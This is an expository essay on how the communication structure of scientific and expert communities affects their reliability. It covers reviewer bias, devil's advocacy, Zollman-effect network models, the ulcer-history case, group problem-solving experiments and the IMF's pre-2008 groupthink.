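Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that shared scientific views matter more than favouritism in explaining why reviewers are more generous to authors close to them in the network. *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether a study is scientifically valid, so their different tastes in what is new or important should matter little. The journal accepts about 70 per cent of submissions and has almost unlimited space, which gives reviewers less reason to do a friend a favour. Reviewers two steps away were also more generous than those further off,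 although neither group had much to gain. The remaining explanation is that people close together in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought and regard the same methods as sound. Even when judging validity alone, reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with an agreement score of 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

This argument is reasonable but does not rule out favouritism. A co-author's co-author may be a former supervisor's current student, or may sit on the next hiring committee. Authors could also suggest reviewers at the time, and had suggested more than half of the past co-authors who reviewed their papers. They presumably chose people who would like the work.

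The scores also can't show who misjudged the papers, since reviewers close to the authors may have been too kind or distant ones too harsh. Connections can also help people recognise good work. Laband and Piette found in 1994 that articles in economics journals received about four more citations on average if the author and editor shared an employer or had doctorates from the same institution.

If shared views are the main cause of bias, barring co-authors from reviewing will remove only part of it, and editors should also choose reviewers from different schools of thought. A member of a physics grants committee once asked for this kind of variety after noticing that all the referees of a proposal came from one camp, which the member called a "mutual admiration society".

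### Assigned and real dissent

If experts follow their colleagues too readily, one remedy is to make sure that somebody disagrees. Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever she thinks of it herself. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared appointed devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree.

Nemeth describes one of these experiments in a book extract, Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people favoured a low sum, as she did. A third person either agreed with them or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. All the arguments were pre-programmed, and the dissenter's were the same in both versions. Afterwards,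 each participant listed her thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) follows up earlier work in which a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt thoughts that bolstered people's original views. Participants in that work did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. Nemeth and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which some participants did know, and assessed the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate.

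In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Bayes' rule suggests another explanation. A devil's advocate would have objected whatever the evidence showed, so her objection itself is no more informative than the agreement of Goldman's devoted disciple, and only her arguments count. A sincere objection also shows that somebody has looked at the case and reached a different conclusion.

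A single colleague who rejects the treatment can break the doctors' cascade, provided everyone knows that she is following her own evidence. Her rejection lowers the odds in the treatment's favour from 3:1 to about 1.3:1, so the next doctor's choice depends on their own evidence. Participants who took the sincere dissenter more seriously may therefore have been reasoning well.

A dissenter can also be useful without being right. Nemeth says that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that even a mistaken challenge makes other people freer to disagree.

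Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so these experiments do not show that real dissent leads to correct decisions. Giving both kinds of dissenter the same arguments made the comparison fair, but it prevented the devil's advocate from doing her main job, which is to raise arguments that nobody else would. A devil's advocate can also voice doubts that colleagues are afraid to express, since people are less likely to hold it against someone who is only doing her job, but the compensation experiment included no frightened colleagues.

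In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, three-person groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that supported their view. Devil's advocacy was less effective.

A more demanding exercise may come closer to real dissent. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist about a company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a case against buying it and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this makes people notice the disadvantages as well as the advantages, but one company's practice is weak evidence that it works.

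Finding a real dissenter is harder than assigning someone the role, because the dissenter must already disagree. A field that has recruited from one school for thirty years may have nobody who does. Research on what happens after a field's leading scientists die suggests that outsiders may be reluctant to enter while those scientists are still in charge.

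## Models in which less communication makes a community more reliable

In some models, a community that honestly shares all its data is more likely to abandon the right answer than one that shares less. This can happen when researchers' beliefs determine which experiments they run next. Publishing the evidence therefore may not protect a research field, even though the doctors in a cascade go wrong because they see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them.

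### A known method and a new one

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Suppose some medical researchers have an old treatment, which they all know helps half of patients, and a new one, which may be better or worse. In each round, every researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she communicates with.

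Researchers learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. If they all come to think that the new treatment is probably worse, they stop testing it and get no evidence that could change their minds. The opposite mistake does not last, because researchers who wrongly favour the new treatment keep using it and eventually see that it does badly.

Suppose the new treatment helps either 60 or 40 per cent of patients, and the true figure is 60. A researcher tries it on ten patients and only three recover. Each success multiplies the odds that the figure is 60 per cent by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three successes and seven failures therefore divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

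| Belief that the new treatment is better | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Old treatment |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.44 | Old treatment |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.78 | 0.64 | New treatment |

If a researcher tries the better treatment on ten patients and only three recover, anyone who hears this result and started with a belief below about 0.84 that the treatment is better gives up on it. When six researchers each try the treatment on ten patients, there is a 29 per cent chance that at least one of them sees three or fewer recoveries.

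### Who hears the bad result

Suppose the six researchers all start with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8. One of them has the bad trial, and each of the others sees five recoveries in ten, which leaves the odds unchanged. If everyone sees every result, all six beliefs fall below one half, and nobody uses the new treatment again.

If the same six people are arranged in a ring, each sees only their own results and those of the colleagues on either side. Only the researcher who gets the bad result and her two neighbours see it, and these three stop testing the treatment. If each of the other three now sees six recoveries in ten, the average for this treatment, each trial multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.25. The two neighbours who stopped each see one such trial per round, and after two rounds these trials have exactly cancelled the bad result. The neighbours start testing again, and their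 results can then lead the researcher who got the bad result to resume too.

Members of the ring have less information than members of the fully connected group, and they reason no better. The ring does better because its members have seen different results and so keep trying different options.

In an example from Zollman, two of four researchers test a better treatment, and each has a 40 per cent chance of a result that counts mildly against it. There is a 16 per cent chance that both get such a result, in which case all four abandon the treatment. If the more optimistic tester had not seen the other's result, her belief in the treatment would have stayed at 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

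### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Bala and Goyal proved that an infinitely long line of people, each seeing only the neighbours on either side, is certain to settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. They then added a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone can see. The community could now fail, because a run of bad luck in the royal family could mislead everybody at once.

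Real communities are finite. The royal family also lets people see more results and gives a few members far more attention than the rest. Zollman used computer simulations to separate these two effects. He compared a cycle (the ring above), a wheel (a cycle with one member whom everyone can see), and a complete network (where everyone sees everyone's results). He ran each simulation 10,000 times, always with the new method slightly better than the old one.

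The cycle was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Ten researchers find the better method in about 89 per cent of runs in a complete network and about 97 per cent in a cycle. Later writers call this the Zollman effect, meaning that a community finds the truth more often when its members see fewer of one another's results.

Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that exist. How unequally the links were distributed was unrelated to success, so the wheel's problem was its number of links rather than the prominent person at its centre. About four times as many people switched methods after disappointing results in dense networks as in sparse ones. When only one person was still testing the new method, a dense network was almost three times as likely as a sparse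 one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

Dense networks were much faster, however, because accurate results spread through them as easily as misleading ones. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group, while the five fastest had every possible link or were missing at most three. Zollman therefore did not recommend isolation in general. Doctors facing an epidemic may prefer a quick answer that is slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas a field choosing a method it will use for decades can wait for a more reliable one.

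### Stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman extended the model to researchers who are unsure about both methods, and varied how firmly they hold their initial beliefs. Each belief works like a record of imaginary earlier trials. Someone who starts with three successes and one failure expects a method to work 75 per cent of the time, as does someone who starts with 3,000 successes and 1,000 failures. If both then see a real experiment succeed in 500 of 1,000 attempts, the first person's estimate falls to 50 per cent, while the second's falls only to 70 per cent.

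The cycle again did better than the wheel and the complete network when researchers held their initial beliefs loosely, but the order reversed when they held them very firmly. Stubborn researchers in a complete network kept testing their preferred methods through early disappointments and saw enough results to agree in the end. In a cycle, they saw too few results to change their minds, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

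Limited information and stubbornness each help on their own, but together they can prevent a community from reaching agreement. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members pursue different approaches long enough to test them and then reach agreement. Lasting disagreement is also harmful, because some researchers keep using the worse method.

### The stomach-ulcer case

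Zollman's 2010 paper offered what looked like a real example. From 1875 some researchers suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, while others blamed acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and in 2005 they received a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

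In Zollman's account, Palmer's study convinced so many people that the field stopped investigating bacteria and lost about thirty years, though a few doctors continued. One of them, John Lykoudis in Greece, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. His case shows that a dissenter who keeps experimenting can correct a community only if his results reach it.

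Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial theory when Palmer published. They searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, whereas 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Research on the bacterial theory had mostly stopped a decade before Palmer's paper, so his paper could hardly have ended it.

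Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong species, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons found they could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors also came to believe stress and personality were important causes, so researchers were weighing many factors rather than choosing between two theories.

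They also doubt that a flawed study can mislead a whole field simply because everyone reads it, since having more readers also means more people might notice the flaw. Palmer himself cited a paper in which two earlier researchers warned that the method he used was unsuitable. The model leaves out this kind of criticism, because its researchers take every result at face value and cannot point out that a colleague used the wrong stain.

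The search covered only English-language papers in one database, and it cannot show why interest in bacteria had faded by 1943. A misleading earlier result may have spread too widely, but nobody has shown this. Radomski and colleagues think a replacement example will be hard to find, because when scientists reject a good theory too early, some usually keep supporting it, which produces a controversy. In the few other cases of premature rejection, such as continental drift, the cause seems to have been prior commitments rather than the rapid spread of bad data. Support for the Zollman effect therefore comes from models and some experiments with small groups of people, not from the history of science.

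### Only for hard problems

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the effect is also fragile within the model. Zollman had set the success rates of the two methods at 50 and 50.1 per cent, with each researcher making 1,000 attempts per round. With so small a difference, a trial of the better method produces fewer than 500 successes, and so counts against it, almost half the time. As the difference grows, misleading trials become rarer and the cycle loses its advantage. The results for groups of ten are:

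| Success rate of the better method | Chance that one trial of 1,000 is misleading | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | Less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None detected |

Less communication improves reliability more when trials are smaller, because short runs of results mislead more often. The benefit mostly disappears in large communities, because the members of a complete network pool so much data that misleading results average out. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle found it in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If each round were a one-month study, the cycle would take about 165 years and would avoid a risk of failure of less than 1 per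 cent.

Zollman had written that the three networks ranked in the same order whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse in his model, but they found no detectable difference between the networks over much of the range they tested. They concluded that the benefit of less communication matters only where researchers are few, data are scarce and the methods are hard to tell apart. Nobody knows how many real fields are like this, so they became less confident that the effect is important in practice.

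The Zollman effect is also largest where a mistake does the least harm. If the better treatment helps 501 patients in 1,000 and the old one helps 500, choosing the old one means that one fewer patient in 1,000 is helped. Small trials are more worrying because they can mislead a community about larger differences. The most plausible setting for the effect is probably a rare disease that a handful of laboratories study, with a dozen patients each.

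Even there, hiding data is an odd remedy, since it withholds results from people who already have too few. Rosenstock and colleagues propose that researchers could instead keep testing a method that currently looks worse, or require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Either would prevent a hasty decision while letting everyone see all the results.

A related model supports the first of these. In 2016 Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman gave each researcher a fixed chance of trying the method she thought was worse. If that chance was low, the cycle did better than the complete network. If it was high, as when Rosenstock and colleagues set it at 35 per cent, the complete network did better. Here too, the differences shrank as the problem became easier. Each researcher would rather leave such tests to somebody else, because they are likely to fail and everyone learns from the result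 no matter who runs them. A funding agency could solve this by paying for some research that most of the field expects to fail.

### Larger communities

Whether a sparse network does better also depends on how long the simulation runs. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) simulated communities of 3 to 96 members and counted how many members had learned, after 2,000 rounds, which of two options was better. In groups of up to eight, sparser networks did better, as Zollman had found. In groups of twelve or more, the best networks had about 35 per cent of the possible links, because with fewer links the right answer had not reached everyone by then.

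After 10,000 rounds, sparser networks did better in groups of up to twelve, and the best density for larger groups had fallen to about 20 per cent. This fits the perfect record of the 100-person cycle, which had as long as it needed to reach agreement. Real fields seldom have unlimited time, so an intermediate density is probably a better target than the sparsest possible network.

In simulations of communities of 48 by Jonard and colleagues, very sparse and fairly dense networks did equally well on average, with about 80 per cent of members right after 2,000 rounds. In the sparse networks, most members were right in practically every run, so an outsider who followed the majority would almost never be wrong. In the dense networks, all members were right in about three-quarters of runs and all were wrong in the rest. Because they agreed completely in both cases, an outsider could not have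 used their agreement to tell whether they were right.

In their model, Jonard and colleagues also divided 96 people into close-knit groups and varied the number of links between them. Groups of 12 to 24 did best, with about a tenth of all links redirected to people chosen at random from the whole community. The first few links between groups helped a great deal, but further ones added little. Silos in the strict sense, with almost no outside contact, therefore did poorly even though some separation helped.

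### Copying what looks successful

Researchers copy one another's methods as well as reading one another's data. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, modelled this as a search among research approaches, each made up of 20 yes-or-no choices about things like questions, tools and techniques. The choices interact, so a researcher who changes one at a time can get stuck with a mediocre approach. For example, a new microscope might be useless without a new way of preparing samples.

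Wu modelled two communities whose researchers copied one another every few rounds. In one, they copied the best approach they could see, and in the other, they copied a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own. The first community improved faster, but the second ended up with better approaches because its members explored more of the possibilities before they agreed. Its advantage was greatest in dense networks, where copying the best approach quickly led everyone to the same one. The result held in every setting Wu tried except some in which researchers copied one another every round and had no time to develop what they had copied.

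This preserves transient diversity without hiding anything, and nobody has to adopt an approach that looks worse than their current one. But individuals still have a reason to defect, because in mixed communities those who copied the best approach did better early on and eventually also benefited from the others' exploration.

Other modellers have found further sources of transient diversity. Gabriel and O'Connor showed in 2021 that mild confirmation bias can make a community more reliable, because researchers who discount unwelcome results test their favoured theories for longer. In 2022 Fazelpour and Steel found a similar benefit from moderate distrust between two subgroups. These models suggest that removing every such flaw from a field could lead researchers to settle questions too soon, though they are not sufficient reason to promote bias or distrust.

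The researchers in Wu's model can see how good each approach is. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates scientists who can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have collected. In each of the 2,301 simulations, 20 to 200 scientists ran experiments on an artificial world and built theories in the form of small neural networks. Louis and Dubova could also check the theories against the artificial world itself. They found that the simulated scientists nearly always overestimated their theories, even when they did not learn from one another, and that the error grew with the complexity of the problem.

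Scientists with a stronger preference for copying theories that looked successful overestimated those theories more. This preference was almost uncorrelated with the average quality of a community's theories (−0.05), but it was correlated with better theories in the worst quarter (0.36) and worse theories in the best quarter (−0.57). Copying spread adequate theories to scientists who had poor ones, but it also left fewer distinct theories from which a very good one might have developed.

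Louis and Dubova then had a program search for the habits that made theories look as successful as possible. It found strong copying and very flexible theories, which can fit accidental patterns in the data. Communities with these habits ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities whose habits were set at random. Influence in these communities was about as unequal as citations are in five real sciences, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.63 to 0.80. This match is weak evidence that real scientists behave this way, since citations can be unequal for many other reasons, such as the age of a paper.

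It is also unclear how much a community loses when its best theories get worse. In medicine or engineering, one excellent theory may be worth more than a hundred adequate ones, but only if people can identify it, and in the most difficult settings the simulated scientists could not. A patient who will see whichever doctor is available might benefit more from better theories among the worst-informed quarter of doctors.

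### Whom researchers talk to

In Zollman's model, extra communication does harm by stopping experiments. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe a different danger in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, one that arises even without experiments. In their model, each of 100 people starts with one piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question, and the average piece is right about 59 per cent of the time. They then meet in pairs and pass on their most reliable pieces of evidence.

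The model varies homophily, the tendency to talk to people who already hold similar views, and the number of pieces of evidence someone can pass on at each meeting. People share evidence in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer and can pass on ten pieces will offer up to eight that support it and two that do not.

When people met at random and could communicate a lot, nearly everyone reached the right answer. When they could communicate a lot but mostly met people who agreed with them, the crowd split into two confident camps, and those who had started with misleading evidence gained least. Limiting communication gave middling results in both cases. Even in the worst conditions, communication usually left the crowd better informed than before.

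The paper's title is stronger than its results. Across all the simulations, the ability to exchange more evidence improved the crowd's beliefs on average, and homophily did more damage than the volume of exchange. Judging by the figures from Stein and colleagues, extra exchange becomes harmful only when homophily is well above average. The people in the model are also imperfect Bayesians. They update correctly on each piece of evidence they receive but, unlike a careful reader of a partisan review, they don't allow for the sender having chosen it partly to match her own view.

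On this model, bringing rival schools together, for example at a conference, should therefore help a research field more than limiting how much each school may circulate among its own members, provided that the schools will listen to each other.

What people share can matter as much as how often they communicate. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists who keep two theories in mind and can share either what each theory predicts or how strongly they favour each one. Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. The phlogiston theory implies that burning material releases a substance and should lose mass, while the oxygen theory implies that it takes in a substance and should gain mass. Eight of the simulated scientists measured the gas taken up, and eight measured the change in mass, which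 was a gain.

When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, those measuring gas favoured phlogiston and those measuring mass favoured oxygen. Once they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The scientists measuring gas had little evidence of their own that could decide the question, so they did well to rely on the others' confidence, though they would have been just as willing to do so if the others' scales had been faulty.

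## Separate subgroups or open exchange: experiments and the IMF before 2008

Large organisations divide their staff into departments, and research fields tend to split into schools. Separate groups can pursue different solutions to the same problem, but one group's good solution helps the others only if they hear about it. Open exchange spreads good solutions quickly, but it can also lead everyone to settle on the first decent solution and stop looking for a better one.

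The Zollman effect is one case of this trade-off, in which researchers choose between two methods. Most practical problems have many possible solutions, which researchers often picture as points on a landscape where height represents quality. If the problem is easy, the landscape has a single hill, and repeated small improvements will lead to the top. On a hard problem with many hills, people who can see only the ground around them may stop at the top of a low one.

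### Simulated organisations

In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated people searching a landscape with many hills, where higher points were better solutions. In one version everyone saw everyone else's solution, and in another each person saw only a few neighbours' solutions. People copied a neighbour who was doing better, or else tried small improvements of their own. The fully connected group improved faster at first, but soon everyone was on the same hill. When people saw only a few neighbours, the leader's solution took many rounds to spread across the network, so people far from the leader had time to find higher hills. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, quote Lazer and Friedman's conclusion that the more efficiently a network spreads information, the worse it performs in the long run.

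Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated an organisation divided into teams. They built on a 1991 model by James March, in which organisations ended up knowing more when their members learned slowly, because beliefs stayed varied for longer. In the new model, people work in teams of seven and learn from six colleagues. Each person holds 100 beliefs in 20 sets of five. A set earns five points if all five beliefs are correct and nothing otherwise, so someone with four correct can't tell from the score that she is close.

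At the start, each belief is equally likely to be right, wrong or missing, so the chance that a person has all five beliefs in a set right is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. The seven members of a team together start with an average of about 0.6 correct sets out of 20. They must learn the rest from other teams or assemble them by chance as they mix their own beliefs.

In each round, people look at the colleagues who score higher than they do. For each of the 100 beliefs, they have a 30 per cent chance of adopting the view that most of these colleagues hold. Fang and colleagues replaced some of the links within teams with links between randomly chosen people, keeping the total number of links the same. They also tested a network with no links between teams and one in which everyone was linked to everyone else.

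| Structure of the organisation | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| No links between teams | Score close to zero |
| Almost no links between teams | Slow learning, and a lower score than with more random links |
| About 10 per cent random links | Highest score, with moderately fast learning |
| All links random | Fast learning, but a lower final score |
| Everyone linked to everyone | Average score of 36.7 out of 100 |

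A few random links between teams left each team time to work out some correct sets of beliefs and let it pass them on. When there were many more links, beliefs across the organisation became uniform too early. Nearly isolated teams kept their variety longest but gained little from it, because they rarely heard of one another's successes. Having a few random links is close to the optimum that Jonard and colleagues found for simulated researchers.

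The model exaggerates the danger of exchange in one respect. Nobody in it has new ideas, so learning stops for good once everyone holds the same beliefs. Real organisations hire new people, and their staff sometimes experiment. In the published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), Fang and colleagues dealt with part of this objection by varying staff turnover, the difficulty of the problem and how fast the environment changed. A moderate number of links between teams still gave the best results.

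### Experiments with people

People may not behave like the members of a simulated organisation, and one large set of experiments contradicted the models. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts describe 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest reward, sharing information through one of eight communication networks. Groups that shared information did better than people who searched independently, because good solutions could spread. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slower ones, even though the map had several peaks, which researchers had expected to favour slow networks.

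Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the opposite with a different task. They had 144 students, in 24 groups of six, mix ingredients in threes to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 trials and earned money according to her total score. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures produced a new ingredient, and each of these began a separate path on which further mixtures produced a second and then a third ingredient. To make the fourth, players had to combine the third ingredients from both paths.

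In half the groups, all six players saw one another's mixtures and scores after every trial. In the other half, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. After that, single players occasionally joined another pair for three trials and then went back, so each pair had four contacts with the others.

| Groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
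|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| The third ingredient on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap of seven groups to none would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

The fully connected groups scored higher early in the game. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so a whole group soon moved onto one path. Anyone who then started on the other path would have earned less for several trials. On average, these groups made their best remedy after 35 trials and did not improve on it in the second half of the game.

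Contact sometimes did harm in the partly connected groups too. In two of them, the pairs started on different paths, but when they met, the less successful pairs switched to the leaders' path and nobody completed the other one.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best remedies required both paths. Their experiment shows that people copy success readily enough to lose one path, but it cannot show how many real problems have this structure. Recipes in the game were also easy to copy. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups may lose skills that are hard to learn, and they expect an intermediate level of contact to be best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) likewise concluded in *Divide and conquer* that populations build up the most knowledge at intermediate levels of separation.

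Groups can also alternate between separation and contact. In 2018 Bernstein, Shore and Lazer gave groups of three the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Some people saw their partners' routes after every round, some only after certain rounds and some never. Groups in constant contact found good routes on average, but groups whose members worked alone found the shortest route more often. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures, and their routes improved most when people saw one another's work after a period apart.

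Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested slow networks with more skilled participants. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models. Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions, which contradicts Mason and Watts's finding.

### Why the results differ

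Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict with Mason and Watts to how the two problems were structured. On the two-dimensional map, a player could try any spot at any time, so a group stuck on a low peak could still find a higher one with a single lucky guess, and a well-connected group would spread the news fastest. In the remedy game, a player could reach the end of the second path only by starting at the bottom and accepting several poor scores on the way, which hardly anyone would do while a colleague's recipe scored higher.

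Earlier experiments support this explanation, because the researchers varied the problem and kept the rest of the set-up similar. Mason, Jones and Goldstone, in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less of it. People also tended to converge on one solution when an equally good alternative existed.

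Separating researchers into subgroups preserves nothing of value if a problem has only one path. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) model this case by treating knowledge as a single ladder. At each turn, a researcher either climbs a step on her own or catches up with a colleague who is higher. In the version where everyone knows who is ahead, only the leaders try new steps. A community of 100 then spends about 8 per cent of its turns on new work, and a community of 10,000 spends less than 1 per cent. With a hundred times as many members, the larger community climbs only ten times as fast.

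Researchers on such a ladder who were cut off from their colleagues would mostly rediscover what others already know. Nunn and colleagues find that the simulated researchers should spend more of their time catching up as the community grows, even when they do not know who is ahead. The model therefore shows a drawback of separation, but it leaves out the benefit by design, since it has only one ladder to climb.

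How people copy one another may also matter. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), Barkoczi and Galesic reproduced both Lazer and Friedman's result and Mason and Watts's by changing how simulated people learned from one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the work, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, and less connected groups did better when members copied the most successful person. People who follow the majority adopt a new solution only after it becomes popular, which gives a group time to explore even if everyone is in touch with everyone else.

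Akçakır and colleagues offer another explanation, that people can do more than copy each other. In their simulation, 16 people search a landscape with many hills, and each has one of 100 skills that lets her see certain solutions others would miss. A person who copies moves to her best neighbour's solution. A person who collaborates stays where she is and asks her neighbours what improvements they can see from there.

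People who only copied each other did better in a line, where each person knew only the people on either side, than in a fully connected network, while those who only collaborated did better in the fully connected network. Compared with working alone, copying in a fully connected group raised the average quality of solutions but made the best solution worse. A group that collaborated first and copied later got the benefits of both without separating anyone.

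This account of how colleagues help one another is plausible, but it fits the earlier experiments poorly. Mason and Watts found that well-connected groups did better, but they attributed the advantage of working together to good solutions spreading through the group, which is closer to copying than to combining skills.

People must also have enough in common to combine what they know. Suppose one researcher knows that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another knows that the enzyme causes a symptom. They can connect the drug with the symptom only because both know about the enzyme. However, neither would add anything if they knew all the same things.

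Kim and Abe (2026), in *Overlap and Topology Shape Synergy in Collective Knowledge Integration*, simulated people combining their knowledge, treating each person's knowledge as part of a larger network of concepts. Combining two people's knowledge created the most new shortcuts between concepts when they had some of it in common, but not too much. This held for four kinds of background network, and for five people as well as two.

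Kim and Abe also counted the unknown concepts linked both to what the two people shared and to what each alone knew, because a joint discovery might occur there. Such concepts were common only when the background network consisted of tight clusters joined by a few long links. Intermediate overlap was again best. Applying these results to departments or schools assumes that a group's knowledge combines the same way as one person's. The simulations also measured only how concepts connect, so they cannot show whether people with moderate overlap reach correct conclusions.

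Of these explanations, the shape of the problem has the best support, because experimenters have varied it with real people. Researchers can make only limited use of it, however, because they seldom know in advance whether the best answer will require combining several lines of work. An organisation that cannot tell might reasonably choose semi-isolated groups with regular contact, since in most of the simulations and experiments the worst long-run results came from either full isolation or full contact.

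Separation also helps only if the pairs take different paths. Three of the partly connected groups in the remedy game failed because all three of their pairs chose the same path. If each pair is equally likely to choose either path, this should happen a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. But if all the players had learned a rule of thumb that gave each pair a 90 per cent chance of choosing path A, all three pairs would choose the same path 73 per cent of the time, and keeping them apart would achieve little.

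### One outlook in many departments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) seems to have been in this position before the financial crisis of 2008. The Fund lends to governments in difficulty. It also monitors its member countries' economies, a task it calls surveillance, but it gave no clear warning of the crisis. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the Fund's work, investigated why and reported in 2011.

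The evaluators described the staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists. The staff generally believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. The evaluators called this groupthink, citing Janis, although they were describing a whole institution and not a committee.

Shared methods made the risks harder to see. The staff's main model for policy discussions represented money and asset markets only crudely. Staff also made too little use of balance-sheet analysis, which compares what banks, firms and households own with what they owe. Stress tests examined whether banks could survive a shock, but typically left out its knock-on effects and sudden shortages of cash. Some officials and staff thought these tests had encouraged complacency because nobody explained their limits.

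The evaluators did not consider lack of data a main cause. Staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, borrowing by financial firms and household finances. In April 2008 the Fund estimated the financial sector's losses without gaining access to any more data. It had also praised some countries' financial systems despite gaps in the data.

Staff at the Fund also tended not to share information or seek advice outside their own units, and one senior staff member compared the place to "little fiefdoms". The Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* had set out some of the risks that led to the crisis, but the Fund never discussed them in its surveillance of the countries with the largest financial centres. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used the report. Departments usually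 reviewed each other's documents only after the authors had made up their minds.

IMF staff rarely cited outside analysts who were pointing to growing risks in financial markets. The evaluators thought that the staff probably knew of this work and that an insular culture explained why they rarely cited it. Much of the Fund's other analysis of member countries also made little reference to outside research.

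These departments did not produce the variety of opinions that a simple view of silos would predict, because their staff shared a profession and relied on similar models. We can infer from their profession that they also had similar training, but the evaluators did not base their explanation on where staff had studied. Dividing experts into departments does not raise their effective number if two macroeconomists in different departments are as likely to make the same mistake as two who share an office.

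IMF staff also deferred to national authorities. They felt uncomfortable challenging the central banks and regulators of rich countries, which had more data on their own banks and employed many highly qualified economists. Officials in each country believed their own financial system was sound, so several IMF teams could reach the same reassuring conclusion without consulting one another.

The Fund's financial-sector specialists did approach problems differently from its macroeconomists. But the macroeconomists undervalued their skills and experience, and the most experienced specialists did not always join the teams that visited major financial centres. The Fund therefore had both of the problems seen in simulations, where too much exchange makes people think alike and too little slows the spread of information.

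With more contact between departments, the country teams might have heard the specialists' concerns, or the specialists might have been persuaded to worry less. The outcome probably depends on whether staff felt free to disagree.

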